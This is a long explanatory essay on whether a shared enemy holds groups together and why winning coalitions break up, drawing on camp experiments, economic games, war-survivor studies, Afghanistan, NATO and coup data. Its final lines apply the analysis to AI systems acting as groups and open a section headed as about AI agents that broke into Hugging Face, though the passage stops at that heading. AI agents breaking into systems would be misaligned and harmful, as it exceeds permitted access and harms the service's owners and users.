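In the most famous experiment on the subject, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues brought 22 boys, aged about 11, to a camp in Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma in 1954. They had divided the boys into two groups of 11, which spent most of the first week hiking, cooking and swimming without meeting. The groups named themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles. The staff then announced a tournament, with medals and pocketknives for the winners and nothing for the losers. The boys burned each other's flags and raided each other's cabins, and Sherif reported that solidarity within each group increased. After the tournament, the staff asked the boys to name their friends, and more than 92 per cent of the names came from their own group.

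In the last stage the staff stopped the contests and arranged problems that neither group could solve alone, such as a failure of the water supply. The Rattlers then chose 36 per cent of their friends from the other group, and the Eagles 23 per cent. These results are little evidence of whether removing an enemy divides a group, though they are sometimes taken as evidence of what happens when a conflict ends. The Rattlers made friends with Eagles, which doesn't mean they fell out with other Rattlers. Sherif had also replaced the rivalry with a shared task, so the experiment didn't test how the groups would have behaved if he had left them alone.

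At an earlier camp, in 1949, Sherif brought two hostile groups closer by giving them an outside team to beat. He did not rely on this method again, because it reduced one conflict by creating a larger one.

The 1954 experiment is also weak evidence that threats unite groups. Sherif had no comparison group that camped for three weeks without a tournament, and boys who live together for that long may grow closer anyway. The staff also chose boys from similar white, Protestant, middle-class families and did a good deal to provoke the hostility. At a camp that Sherif had abandoned the year before, putting boys into rival teams was evidently not enough to make them enemies. The writer Gina Perry describes in *The Lost Boys* (2018) how those boys, who had made friends before the staff divided them, resisted attempts to set them against each other and began to suspect the adults.

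### Games in which groups compete

Economists study cooperation with the public-goods game, which has the advantage that players' choices cost them money. Suppose four players receive 20 coins each. Without knowing what the others will do, each decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four, whatever each put in.

| | Each contributor ends with | Each free rider ends with |
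|---|---|---|
| All four contribute everything | 40 | – |
| Three contribute everything, one keeps everything | 30 | 50 |
| Nobody contributes | – | 20 |

The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player gets back only half a coin for every coin they put in. In repeated games, contributions usually start fairly high and then decline.

In 2009 the Finnish biologists Mikael Puurtinen and Tapio Mappes compared groups that played such a game alone with groups that competed against each other. Players contributed more when their group had a rival. They also felt angrier with free riders and guiltier when they contributed little themselves.

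Competition may have this effect because it changes what a contribution earns. Suppose that for every coin by which one group's contributions exceed the other's, the experimenter takes two coins from the group that gave less and shares them among the members of the group that gave more. A player who puts in an extra coin gets half a coin back from the pot and another half from the rival group. Since the player recovers the whole coin, even a selfish player might contribute. The anger and guilt suggest that the players were doing more than calculating, but the higher contributions alone cannot show that they had become attached to each other.

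The anthropologists Silva and Mace (2015) also object, in *Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation*, that experimenters design these games so that the more cooperative group always wins, which doesn't always happen in real conflicts. In Northern Ireland, for example, recent disputes have mostly been about schools, housing and flags, and a neighbourhood may gain nothing in them by being generous.

If payoffs explain the effect, contributions should return to their usual level when the competition stops, but not fall below it. To test removal directly, researchers could let groups compete for several rounds, end the contest, and compare their later contributions with those of groups that never had a rival.

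### People who have lived through a war

*Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016) combined data from 16 studies of people who had lived through war. Much of the evidence comes from Sierra Leone, where a civil war lasted from 1991 to 2002. In a national survey a few years later, 44 per cent of people said someone in their household had been killed. Members of households that had suffered violence were more active in local life than others, and were 6.5 percentage points more likely to attend community meetings.

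In another Sierra Leone study, conducted eight years after the war, people divided rewards between themselves and a stranger. When the stranger came from their own village, direct victims of the war were 23 percentage points less likely to choose selfishly than people who had escaped the violence. The violence made no comparable difference when the stranger came from a distant village.

Across all 16 studies, the average effect on cooperation was small, at 0.07 to 0.08 of a standard deviation. In games played with members of a person's own group, the effect was about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average victim was more generous towards the group than about 60 per cent of non-victims. The effects on behaviour towards outsiders and on how much people said they trusted others were both close to zero.

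Two of the findings fit badly with the idea that a common enemy unites a group. Victims of ordinary crime show much the same increase in cooperation as victims of war, although a burglar threatens a household rather than a whole people. In Tajikistan, where neighbours often fought each other in the civil war of 1992–1997, victims trusted others from their own village less. They did join more local groups, perhaps because they could choose whom they met there.

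Bauer and colleagues found no sign that the effect fades. The studies took place from six months to more than ten years after the violence, and the later ones found effects at least as large as the earlier ones. At first sight, this counts against the claim that removing an enemy divides a group, since most of these wars were over.

Ayelet Gneezy and Daniel Fessler got a different result in Israel. According to Live Science's *War's Cost*, Gneezy had run games in a Tel Aviv retirement community and planned to repeat them after a terrorist attack. Nine months later, Israel and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, fought a 34-day war. She repeated the games during the war and again a year after it, with new volunteers.

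Some of the volunteers played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything, so people who reject offers give up money to punish someone they think unfair. About 12 per cent rejected an offer of 30 per cent of the money in peacetime, compared with 40 per cent during the war.

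Others played the trust game, in which the first player sends money to the second, the experimenter triples it, and the second decides how much to send back. In peacetime, second players returned about the same proportion however much they had received. In wartime, they rewarded generosity and punished meanness. A first player who sent a few dollars got back only about a quarter of that money, while one who sent the full 50 dollars got back about 75.

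A year after the war, behaviour in both games had returned to its pre-war level. This supports the claim that cohesion declines when a threat recedes, but it fell no further than that level, as in the example of the group that goes back to 50.

The study is small, with only 50 participants in the data Bauer and colleagues used. It also had no comparison group elsewhere, so anything else that changed in Tel Aviv during those weeks could have affected the results. Silva and Mace report that the players who moved first were no more generous in wartime than in peacetime. So the war may have made people keener to enforce cooperation without making them more cooperative. Enforcement does not always help a group either, since *Reward and punishment in a team contest* cites an experiment in which punishment stopped helping once players could punish the punishers. And Hezbollah survived, so the Israelis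 still had an enemy, though a quieter one.

### Why one effect lasted and the other did not

The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers compared different things. Gneezy and Fessler compared one community at three times. The studies that Bauer and colleagues reviewed mostly compared people whom war had hurt badly with people it had hurt less.

Suppose that soon after a war the victims in a village score 60 for cooperation and their neighbours score 50. Ten years later the victims score 50 and the neighbours 40. The gap is still 10, so a study comparing the two groups would report a lasting effect even though both had become less cooperative. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot show what a war does to a whole society, so the persistence they found is compatible with a general decline in cooperation after the danger ends.

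The people studied also differed in how directly war had affected them. Many of the victims in Sierra Leone had lost relatives or been attacked themselves, whereas the pensioners in Tel Aviv lived near a war that mostly affected other people. Age may matter too. *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism* describes the research in Georgia and Sierra Leone as showing a lasting effect mainly on people who were between about 7 and 20 during the war, with little change in those who were older. On that evidence, one would not expect a short war to have a lasting effect on elderly Israelis.

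If this is right, danger might briefly change how most people behave and permanently change some of the young people who suffer from it. The lasting part of a society's wartime cohesion would disappear as that generation died, even if the enemy remained.

### Riots in Belfast and a ceasefire in Israel

Silva and Mace repeated the before-and-after design with groups that had a long history of conflict. They surveyed two Belfast neighbourhoods in May 2012. In December the city council voted to fly the Union flag on only 18 days a year, and months of rioting followed, involving Protestants, Catholics and the police. The researchers went back during the riots, and again in May and June 2013.

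Each person who answered the questionnaire received five £1 coins and could drop any of them into a collecting box. The box was for a Catholic primary school, a Protestant primary school or the charity Save the Children. People didn't know that this was an experiment, so they behaved more naturally than they would have in a laboratory game.

Donations fell by an average of £1.03 during the riots. People gave about £1.23 less to schools of their own religion, although the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no change. After the riots, donations to those schools rose by about £1.04. So cooperation within each community fell during the riots and recovered afterwards, which is the opposite of what both claims predict.

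This is an imperfect test of either claim, because giving money to a primary school does nothing to stop a riot, so Stein's condition that cooperation can meet the danger was missing. The residents also reported feeling only slightly more threatened than usual, and there were just 228 donation decisions across the three periods. But the result shows that conflict with a familiar enemy can make people less generous to their own side.

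The most direct recent evidence on an enemy's removal comes from the war in Gaza. For *Conflict events, cooperation and trust in an ongoing war*, Hug, Penić and colleagues (2026) surveyed successive samples of Israeli Jews during the war about their trust in their own group and in the other side. Trust appears to have deteriorated after the ceasefire of early 2025, and preliminary results suggest that this was partly because of people's emotions about the conflict.

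This fits the idea that the end of a threat reopens old divisions, but there are other explanations. Israelis disagreed bitterly about the terms of the ceasefire, which lasted only two months, and probably few of them thought the danger was over. A decline in trust towards Palestinians would also have no bearing on Israeli cohesion. The paper is an incomplete draft, and the result may change.

### Foreign threats and American parties

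Many American commentators attribute their country's political divisions to the collapse of the Soviet Union. This is the Roman argument with a different enemy, and some hope that fear of China will bring the parties together again. Myrick, in *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (2021), objects that the end of the Cold War is a poor test. At about the same time, the southern states were moving to the Republicans, income inequality was rising, and Congress was changing its rules in ways that rewarded party discipline. Any of these could have divided the parties even if the Soviet Union had survived.

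She therefore looked at shorter periods. She first trained a program to guess speakers' party from what they said in Congress about a foreign country. If a crisis united the parties, their speeches should have become harder to tell apart. The program guessed correctly about three-quarters of the time, and a crisis with that country lowered its accuracy by at most about one percentage point.

Myrick then used 1,457 Gallup polls from 1953 to 2012 to measure the gap between how Democrats and Republicans rated the president. The gap narrowed a little during international crises, by 0.15 to 0.25 of a standard deviation. By the next poll, usually a week or two later, half the effect had gone and the rest was too small to distinguish from chance. Elections and the level of conflict in Congress explained far more of the gap than crises did.

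Finally, in June 2019, she ran an experiment on 2,500 Americans. Some read a report on the threat from China, which she attributed to nonpartisan experts or to the Trump administration, and others read nothing. Attributing the report to experts brought Democrats and Republicans closer together in how threatening they thought China was, but attributing it to the Trump administration made the difference between them twice as large as among people who had read nothing. Neither version made them like each other noticeably better. People who had read nothing rated their own party 53 points above the other on a 100-point scale, and the gap was one to three points smaller among those who had read a report, a difference that could easily be chance.

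By 2023 the two parties agreed more about China. Yeung and Xu, in *Do External Threats Increase Bipartisanship in the United States?*, repeated the experiment that September with 3,335 Democrats and Republicans and added a version that named the Biden administration. This time supporters of both parties became more willing to take a hard line with China, whichever source they read. But on four measures they disliked each other as much as before. *Us And Them* (2025) also found that a vivid foreign threat does not reduce polarisation by itself. It proposes that such a threat does so only when leaders of both parties agree about the danger.

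Despite negative results in other studies, researchers found that reminding Americans of Russia's invasion of Ukraine slightly reduced hostility between the parties and increased cooperation in a game played for money. Overall, though, foreign threats seem to increase Americans' agreement about a foreign country more than their tolerance of each other.

These experiments all add a threat or remind people of one, so they cannot show what happens when a threat disappears. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the parties came together, but within two years they were further apart than Myrick had found them at any earlier time. That resembles the fall from 70 to 30, except that the United States was still fighting the people who had attacked it, so unity can evidently collapse while the enemy is still there.

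### Leaders who start or invent a conflict

If an enemy unites a group, a leader in trouble has a reason to find an enemy. Political scientists call this the diversionary theory of war. The usual example is Argentina in 1982. On 30 March the military government sent police to break up a large demonstration against it in the main square of Buenos Aires. On 2 April it invaded the Falkland Islands, which Argentina claimed and Britain governed, and cheering crowds filled the same square. Argentine forces surrendered on 14 June, and the president, General Galtieri, lost power within days.

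Historians disagree about whether the junta invaded for this reason, since the navy had been planning the operation for months. The crowds show that a conflict can win support for an unpopular government, but the support did not outlast the defeat. It is also unclear how much more loyal to each other Argentines had become, since many had already agreed about the islands.

A foreign threat may not win over a leader's opponents. *Domestic Political Consequences of International Rivalry* argues that a long rivalry with another state affects a government's supporters and opponents differently, and that it can worsen unrest instead of calming it. This fits Stein's conditions, since people who regard their own government as the main danger have little reason to rally to it against a foreign enemy. Myrick similarly warns that American politicians who exaggerate foreign threats may deepen the divisions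 they hope to heal.

Exaggerating a threat can make members of a small group cooperate more. Pat Barclay and Stephen Benard tested this in *Who Cries Wolf, and When?* (2013) with a game in which members had to contribute to protect the group from a threat. Players could pay to make the threat look worse to the others. Those in privileged positions paid more for this, especially when they had to compete to keep their positions. The deception was worth the money, because the others contributed more to the group and competed less for the privileged positions.

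The players in that game could not check how large the threat was. If a group has visibly beaten all its opponents, its leaders would find it harder to invent an outside threat. They could still claim to have found traitors within the group, but then some members would have reason to fear the leaders, and not everyone would share the same threat.

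## What winning coalitions do next

Allies need each other's help to beat an enemy, but once they have won, some may gain more by shutting out a partner than by sharing with it. A coalition can therefore break up even if fear and luxury play no part and nobody's character or feelings change. The argument would apply equally to members that never age, such as AI systems.

The enemy matters in this account too, because it makes each ally useful to the others. Once it is defeated, some allies are no longer needed. In Sallust, by contrast, the enemy matters because people fear it.

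### Riker's size principle

The American political scientist William Riker gave the argument a precise form in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962). He claimed to have proved that, under certain conditions, the only coalitions that form are minimal winning ones. A minimal winning coalition is an alliance that would no longer win if any one member left. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Size Principle* reproduces his conditions, which describe a particular kind of game:

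- Several players compete for a fixed prize, so whatever some of them gain the others lose. Game theorists call this zero-sum.
- Players can make side payments, which means they can buy each other's support.
- Players are rational and want as much of the prize as they can get.
- Players have perfect information, so nobody has to guess how strong the others are or what they have done.

The reasoning behind the principle is that a member whose help the coalition doesn't need still takes a share of the prize, leaving less for the others.

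Riker also offered a looser version for real life, in which people make their coalitions "just as large as they believe will ensure winning and no larger". An alliance unsure of its enemy's strength will therefore take on extra members as insurance. After a complete victory, it no longer needs them.

The proof itself has a flaw. *A Research Note on the Size of Winning Coalitions* gives counter-examples and concludes that the principle does not hold in general. One can prove a limit only on how many players come out ahead, and the winning coalition may be larger than that limit. An unneeded ally might, for example, accept a loss to stay in because it would lose even more outside. Winners can therefore profit from a partner's weakness by keeping it on worse terms instead of expelling it.

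### Three allies after a victory

Three allies, A, B and C, have strengths of 25, 20 and 15, and they face an enemy of strength 40. A side is sure of winning if it has more than half of the total, which is 100. Together the allies have 60. If even the weakest of them went over to the enemy, the enemy's side would have 55, so the alliance needs all three. (The enemy and C would make a smaller winning coalition than the three allies do. We have to assume that none of the allies trusts the enemy to share.)

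The three allies win, and the enemy's strength disappears. The allies have a combined strength of 60, so more than 30 is now enough to win, and any two of them can exclude the third. The spoils are worth 100.

| Coalition | Strength | Equal shares | Shares in proportion to strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 60 | 33 each | A 42, B 33, C 25 |
| A and B | 45 | 50 each | A 56, B 44 |
| A and C | 40 | 50 each | A 62.5, C 37.5 |
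| B and C | 35 | 50 each | B 57, C 43 |

Every ally would rather be in a pair than in the full alliance. If they share the spoils equally, none of them has a reason to prefer one partner to another. But if they divide the spoils in proportion to strength, B and C each do better with each other than with A. They therefore form the smallest winning pair and shut out A, the strongest ally and the one that contributed most to the victory.

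B and C's bargain isn't safe either, because A can offer C 60 and keep 40, which leaves both A and C better off. B can then make A a better offer. No division of the spoils can end the bidding, because at least one ally always has a share that the other two could take and split.

The cost of fighting may prevent all this. Compared with an equal three-way split, B and C gain 33 between them by excluding A, so they would lose by going to war with A if the war destroyed more than a third of the spoils. Foresight may prevent it too. If B and C destroyed A, B would be stronger than C and could take everything. C is safe only while A remains a possible partner, and the weaker member of any other pair would be in the same position. Allies who foresee this might therefore stay at peace without any attachment to each other, much as Polybius thought the consuls, Senate and people of Rome did.

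Octavian, Mark Antony and Lepidus went through something like this while Sallust was writing. They divided the Roman state between them and defeated Caesar's assassins at Philippi in 42 BC. In 36 BC Octavian won over Lepidus's soldiers and forced him out of power, and within five years Octavian was at war with Antony. Lepidus was the weakest of the three and was forced out first, perhaps because he was the easiest to remove, whereas in the example the strongest went first.

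### Allies who are afraid of winning

An ally that expects to be shut out may prefer not to win. Suppose A holds territory worth 20 while the war goes on. After a victory, A will have 50 if it ends up in the winning pair and nothing if it doesn't. A then gains from victory only if its chance of being in the pair is above 40 per cent. If B and C are plainly getting on well, A might hold its troops back or come to terms with the enemy.

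Fotini Christia, a political scientist at MIT, found such calculations throughout civil wars with more than two sides. In *Alliance Formation in Civil Wars* (2012), she argues that every armed group wants to belong to a coalition big enough to win but small enough to leave the group a large share of power afterwards. Groups don't settle into such a coalition because nobody can enforce a promise about how power will be divided. A weaker partner knows that the stronger one may turn on it after the war, so it often changes sides, which prolongs the war.

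In the example the strongest ally had most to fear, whereas Christia expects the weaker ones to be afraid. Who has most to fear depends on whether one ally is stronger than the others combined. If the strengths had been 35, 15 and 10, the first ally could have beaten the other two together after the victory and would have needed neither of them.

Christia interviewed dozens of political leaders and warlords during two years of field research in Afghanistan and Bosnia, and compared 53 multiparty civil wars, according to MIT News' *How civil wars evolve*. In the wars she studied, alliances shifted about once every three years on average, and 46 per cent of the original warring parties in a typical conflict suffered an internal split or takeover. Language, religion and ethnicity stayed much the same throughout these wars, so they can't easily explain the changing alliances. She argues that leaders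 chose their partners for reasons of power and then told their followers what the two groups had in common.

She also found that winning battles tends to hold a single group together, because its local commanders become convinced that they are on the right side. Losses divide it, especially when some commanders suffer more than others. Success can therefore strengthen each group while weakening the alliance between them. But most of her evidence is about groups that were still fighting, so it shows more about how the prospect of victory affects allies than about how they behave once they have won.

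Other scholars doubt that the theory covers as many wars as she claims. In *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 2* (McAllister, Mampilly and colleagues, 2013), a set of reviews of the book, Costantino Pischedda points out that a coalition with barely enough strength to win will fight a longer war and may lose it. Groups that want to limit their losses should therefore keep a spare ally until victory is certain. This correction is sensible, and it implies that the moment of victory is more dangerous, because the spare ally is then no longer worth its share.

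Pischedda's counter-examples are harder to answer. In Algeria in the mid-1950s, the National Liberation Front wiped out a rival independence movement while it faced a French army of about 400,000. The Tamil Tigers destroyed most of the other Tamil rebel groups in 1986, when the Sri Lankan government was still the strongest force in the war. Neither group was close to victory, and Pischedda suggests that each wanted to be the only rebel organisation and to absorb its rivals' followers. In Bosnia, Muslims and Croats fought each other in 1993 and 1994 although the Serbs were stronger than both, and American pressure brought the two back together.

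Zachariah Mampilly, another reviewer, objects that Christia treats followers as if they always obeyed their commanders. When the Tamil Tigers' eastern commander broke away in 2004, many eastern Tamils stayed with the organisation, and the two sides killed each other in large numbers. Followers' attachment to their group can therefore limit the bargains leaders can make. This attachment is one of the few signs in this literature of anything like Ibn Khaldun's group feeling.

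### The Afghan mujahideen

The best-documented case of a winning coalition turning on itself is Afghanistan in 1992. The Soviet Union had invaded in 1979 to save a communist government. The mujahideen, a loose collection of resistance parties, fought the Soviets until they withdrew ten years later, and then fought President Najibullah's government, which the Soviets had left behind.

The mujahideen parties had little cohesion to lose. According to Human Rights Watch's *Historical Background*, they were never really united, and some of them fought occasional battles with each other even during the Soviet occupation. The United States, Saudi Arabia and Pakistan made this worse by giving a disproportionate share of weapons to one party, Hezb-e Islami, whose leader, Gulbuddin Hekmatyar, demanded a share of power to match. Other commanders believed they had fought just as hard with less help.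 As the mujahideen took more territory from the government, they fought each other more often.

Soviet aid to Najibullah ended on 1 January 1992, and in March he agreed to resign. The next day his main general in the north, the Uzbek commander Abdul Rashid Dostum, defected and joined forces with mujahideen commanders. On 24 April, just as Hekmatyar was about to seize Kabul, Dostum's troops and those of Ahmad Shah Massoud, the leading commander of the Jamiat party, entered the city first. The government's forces did not resist, but Dostum's and Massoud's troops spent the next two days driving Hekmatyar's men out of the city.

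Meanwhile the party leaders were in Peshawar, Pakistan, dividing up the state. They agreed that one would be president for two months and another for the next four, and that the parties would share the ministries. Country Studies' *The Peshawar Accord, April 25, 1992* observes that none of the parties considered dissolving itself now that the war against the communists was over. Human Rights Watch says the agreement left Hekmatyar out of the government entirely, but the text of the accord in PA-X, a database of peace agreements, assigns the office of prime minister to his party.

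If the text is right, Hekmatyar was offered a share of power and fought anyway. He may have wanted more. He also had good reason to doubt that the office would give him much power, because his rivals' soldiers held the city and Massoud was minister of defence. PA-X's *Peshawar Accord* (1992) records no enforcement mechanism in the agreement and no international force to supervise it. In late May Massoud and Hekmatyar agreed again that Hekmatyar would be prime minister. Within a week somebody fired a rocket at the president's plane, the president blamed Hekmatyar and agents of the old government, and the deal collapsed.

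Two other parties, Ittihad and Wahdat, had also begun to fight in the west of the city. Human Rights Watch's *The Battle for Kabul* reports that some observers traced the fighting to their soldiers tearing down posters of each other's leaders. In August Hekmatyar bombarded the whole city and killed between 1,800 and 2,500 people. He probably had too few troops to capture Kabul, and he seems to have wanted to force the government to give him a better deal.

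Over the next six years almost any alliance was possible. Christia notes that Dostum fought beside Massoud and later against him, and that the leader of Wahdat fought Hekmatyar and then joined him. The bidding among A, B and C in the example continues in the same way. In May 1997 the commander Abdul Malik Pahlawan let the Taliban into the northern city of Mazar-i-Sharif in return for a share of power. Two days later he concluded that his share would be smaller than he had hoped, and he joined two other groups in driving the Taliban out. Even the Taliban, who had conquered almost 90 per cent of the country by the autumn of 1998, suspected one another. Their leader, Mullah Omar, issued a decree begging his followers to stop accusing each other behind their backs.

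Ibn Khaldun's theory can't explain why the mujahideen split, because the winners were fighting each other within hours of entering the capital and had no time to grow soft. The loss of a common enemy is harder to rule out, since the government had been collapsing for months and the parties feared it less and less. But we would expect the parties to fight over different things depending on whether fear or payoffs explain the split. If they had only been acting on old hatreds that fear had held back, Hekmatyar would have had little reason to accept an office, even briefly, or to bombard the city for better terms.

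Old hatreds did matter, though. *Post-Cold War State Disintegration*, an account of the failed peace plan, describes how Najibullah's party split and its factions joined their former enemies along ethnic lines. Human Rights Watch describes the same pattern, with Pashtun officials joining Hekmatyar and Tajik officers joining Massoud. Identity seems to have influenced whom people trusted in the first weeks, before calculations about power led their commanders to ally across ethnic lines. *The Missing Ingredient* adds that even the more unified parties, such as Jamiat, had no agreed idea of how to organise the Afghan state. A perfectly enforceable division of ministries would not have solved that problem.

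### NATO without the Soviet Union

Alliances between states often end soon after they win. The National Interest's *Is There Life After Victory?* notes that the alliance against imperial Germany had ended by 1920, and that the US-Soviet partnership lasted only a few months after the Second World War. Once the enemy is no longer a threat, allies worry about what their partners will do with their power.

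NATO is a major exception. The United States, Canada and ten European states founded it in 1949 as a defence against the Soviet Union, which dissolved in 1991. Many realist scholars, who hold that states form alliances only to meet threats, predicted that NATO would then break up. Wallander (2000), in *Institutional Assets and Adaptability*, asked why it still existed a decade later.

Wallander argues that institutions persist partly because they are harder to create than to maintain. Many still disappear, though, and she argues that an alliance's survival also depends on what its rules and procedures are good for. Some, such as plans to stop Soviet tanks in Germany, are useful only against an outside threat. Others help members deal with their mistrust of each other. A joint command lets each government see what its partners' armies are doing, so none can easily prepare to attack another.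 West Germany's army had been under NATO command since the 1950s, which reassured neighbours that Germany had occupied a decade earlier. An alliance with enough procedures of this kind remains useful to its members after its enemy has gone.

John Ikenberry, an American scholar of international relations, explains the same fact by looking at the strongest member. His *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* argues that realists underestimate how far institutions bind the states that join them. *After Victory* sets out his wider theory about the winners of major wars. A state that has just won a war frightens its own allies. If it joins institutions that limit its ability to abandon or dominate them, it gives up some freedom of action, and they have less reason to combine against it. Talbert (2019), in a review of *After Victory*, sums up the finding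 as a paradox: the winners since 1648 that limited their own power were the most successful at keeping it.

In the earlier example, an ally with a strength of 35 can't be outvoted or outfought by allies with 15 and 10, so they need some guarantee that it will behave well. But nobody stands above the strongest state to enforce its promises. Ikenberry's institutions leave a state worse off if it breaks its promises, though they can't force it to keep them. That seems to have been enough for NATO, while the mujahideen had no such institutions.

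NATO also had an easier problem than the mujahideen because its members had no spoils to divide. The Soviet Union broke up into independent states, so NATO governments did not have to share out territory such as Ukraine. The alliance's protection was not a fixed prize either, since defending Norway did not leave Italy undefended. Riker's principle assumes that each extra member leaves less for the others, so it gives no reason to expect such an alliance to shrink. NATO grew instead, admitting new members from 1999.

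An alliance can survive without being cohesive. NATO governments cut their defence budgets during the 1990s and quarrelled bitterly over the invasion of Iraq in 2003. NATO's survival shows that an organisation can outlast the danger it was built for, although in this case the threat had shrunk rather than disappeared, since Russia kept its nuclear weapons. It does not show how much the members would have sacrificed for each other in those years, because that was never tested.

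### Regimes that came from revolutions

Some winners have spoils to divide and still hold power for a long time. In *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability*, Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues (2020) studied every authoritarian regime between 1900 and 2015 and found that those that came to power through a violent social revolution, as in Russia, China, Cuba and Vietnam, were unusually durable. Revolutionary autocracies lasted nearly 40 years on average and others about 15, according to Inkstick's *Revolutions and Lasting Change, Part II*.

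Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, two of the researchers, also calculated that revolutionary regimes broke down at barely a fifth of the annual rate of other autocracies, according to Democracy Paradox's *Why Social Revolutions Produce Durable Authoritarianism* (2022). At a constant risk, revolutionary regimes would last five times as long as the others, but their average lifespan is less than three times as long. This is probably because many were still in power when the researchers stopped counting, so the average understates their full lifespans. According to Levitsky and Way (2022), every communist regime that survived into the twenty-first century had grown out of a violent revolution.

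Levitsky and Way, in *Revolution and Dictatorship*, attribute this durability to what happens just after the victory. Revolutionaries attack property, religion and foreign interests, which provokes a counter-revolutionary war. The war nearly destroys the new regime, but a regime that survives comes out with a united leadership and a strong state. In an interview, *Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way on the Durable Authoritarianism of Revolutionary Regimes* (2022), Way said that Lenin, Stalin and Mao lashed out at the whole capitalist world and that this recklessness helped their regimes last.

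This partly supports the Roman argument, because the rulers who lasted were those who kept making enemies. But the same war leaves behind a ruling party that commands its own army and has destroyed every rival organisation. The Tamil Tigers and the Algerian National Liberation Front tried to reach that position before they had won. Such a party would be hard to remove even if its leaders disliked each other and feared nobody abroad. The war also eliminates revolutionaries who can't work together, so some of the survivors may have been united from the beginning.

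The death of the founders should be a good test of whether the bond lasts. An average of nearly 40 years is about one generation by Ibn Khaldun's reckoning, and a revolutionary who took power at 30 would be 70 by then. The founders were therefore still alive for much of the time these regimes are recorded as lasting. The best-known regimes that outlived their founders had different outcomes. The last Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was born fourteen years after the revolution, and the regime collapsed under him in 1991. In China, Deng Xiaoping, who had fought in the civil war, died in 1997, and the Communist Party is still in power. Two cases are too few to show whether a party's rules can replace the founders' experience of fighting together, though China suggests that a regime can survive its founders' deaths.

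### Most dictators fall to their own side

A regime can last while the people who run it destroy each other. After Lenin's death in 1924, Stalin sided with Zinoviev and Kamenev to push Trotsky aside. He then sided with Bukharin against Zinoviev and Kamenev, and later turned on Bukharin. He had all four killed by 1940, and the regime lasted another half-century.

Stalin faced a normal threat from his colleagues, though they were unusual in failing to stop him. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Svolik compiled a list of all 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and could establish how 303 of them lost it.

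| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls all 205 removals by insiders coups, whether or not soldiers carried them out. The count excludes leaders who died naturally, lost a vote or handed power to an heir. Since roughly two-thirds of dictators in the period lost power unconstitutionally, insiders removed a little under half of all dictators in the period.

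Kendall-Taylor and Frantz find in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that since the Cold War, coups have accounted for a smaller share of exits from power and popular revolts for a larger one. They attribute this partly to the decline of military regimes, which made up 38 per cent of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 and had fallen below 10 per cent when they wrote.

Svolik explains the coups with the same problem that Christia found among armed groups. A dictator rules with allies, and no independent authority can make him keep his promises to them. He would like to take some of their power, and only their threat to overthrow him deters him. They can't be sure that a rebellion would succeed, so they sometimes tolerate a small power grab. If he gets away with several, he may become too strong for them to remove. Svolik calls such rulers established autocrats, and they leave office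 for other reasons. Foreign troops removed Saddam Hussein, an uprising removed Muammar Gaddafi, and a stroke killed Stalin.

Svolik's account matches Ibn Khaldun's second stage, in which the ruler excludes the men who brought him to power, but it doesn't rely on the pride Ibn Khaldun thought innate or the kinship that makes relatives dangerous. It is also less fatalistic. Ruling councils and politburos that meet regularly under known rules let allies see what the leader is doing. This prevents coups that start from a misunderstanding and makes it harder for him to take more power unnoticed, though violence remains the last resort.

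His figures do not show that winning makes insiders more dangerous, because they don't separate rulers who still had strong enemies from rulers who had none. Insiders also have a practical advantage, since they already have guns and access to the palace. A coup may also leave the ruling group intact. When Leonid Brezhnev and his colleagues removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, they did what Ibn Khaldun's tribesmen do when they replace a leading family that has become unfit to rule.

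The fear of exclusion can even make supporters loyal. *Policy Failure and Political Survival* sets out selectorate theory, which compares the number of supporters a leader needs with the number of people he could choose them from. If a leader needs 10 supporters and there are only 20 candidates, a supporter who helps to overthrow him has about an even chance of a place under the next leader. If there are 1,000 candidates, the chance is 1 per cent, and the supporter will probably stay loyal even to a bad leader. In the example with three allies, each could threaten to leave because nobody was so easy to replace.

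### What separates the coalitions that split from those that held

The cases differ in at least three ways that could explain their outcomes.

| Winners | Could one member's gains come from another's share? | Could anything hold members to a bargain? | Armed organisations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mujahideen, 1992 | Yes (ministries, Kabul) | No | Several | War among the winners |
| United States and Soviet Union, 1945 | Yes (influence over Europe and Asia) | No | Two | Rivalry, but no direct war |
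| NATO, 1991 | Very little | Partly (joint command, binding institutions) | Many | Alliance continued |
| Revolutionary parties | Yes (offices) | Partly (party rules, or a dominant leader) | Usually one | Regime lasted, often with purges |

Separate armies endanger a coalition when they also have something to take from each other. Every large NATO member had its own army, and that alone didn't split the alliance. The leaders of a single armed organisation can still quarrel over offices, but the losers usually have no army to take with them, so the quarrel ends in a purge or a coup instead of a civil war. The difference may be small for the loser, but it would matter to outsiders hoping for the ruling group to collapse.

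The effect of enforcing bargains is hard to separate from the effects of the other two conditions, because in these cases the winners with the best institutions also had the least to divide or only one army. Testing whether institutions alone could hold a coalition together would require a case with strong institutions, rich spoils and several armies. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided war for another reason, the harm that fighting would probably do, which came to include nuclear destruction.

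When Carthage fell, the Romans had a great deal to divide, but they had one state and its armies still obeyed it, so crowds carried out the first political killings. Full civil war began only when soldiers followed Sulla against the city, and Rome in effect had several armed organisations. The civil wars ended when Octavian brought the armies back under a single command.

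## How AI systems behave as groups

No group of AI systems has defeated its opponents, so researchers can only observe what AI systems do for each other while they still have a problem to solve. Most of this evidence dates from 2025 and 2026 and concerns AI agents, programs in which a language model decides what to do next and uses software tools to do it.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

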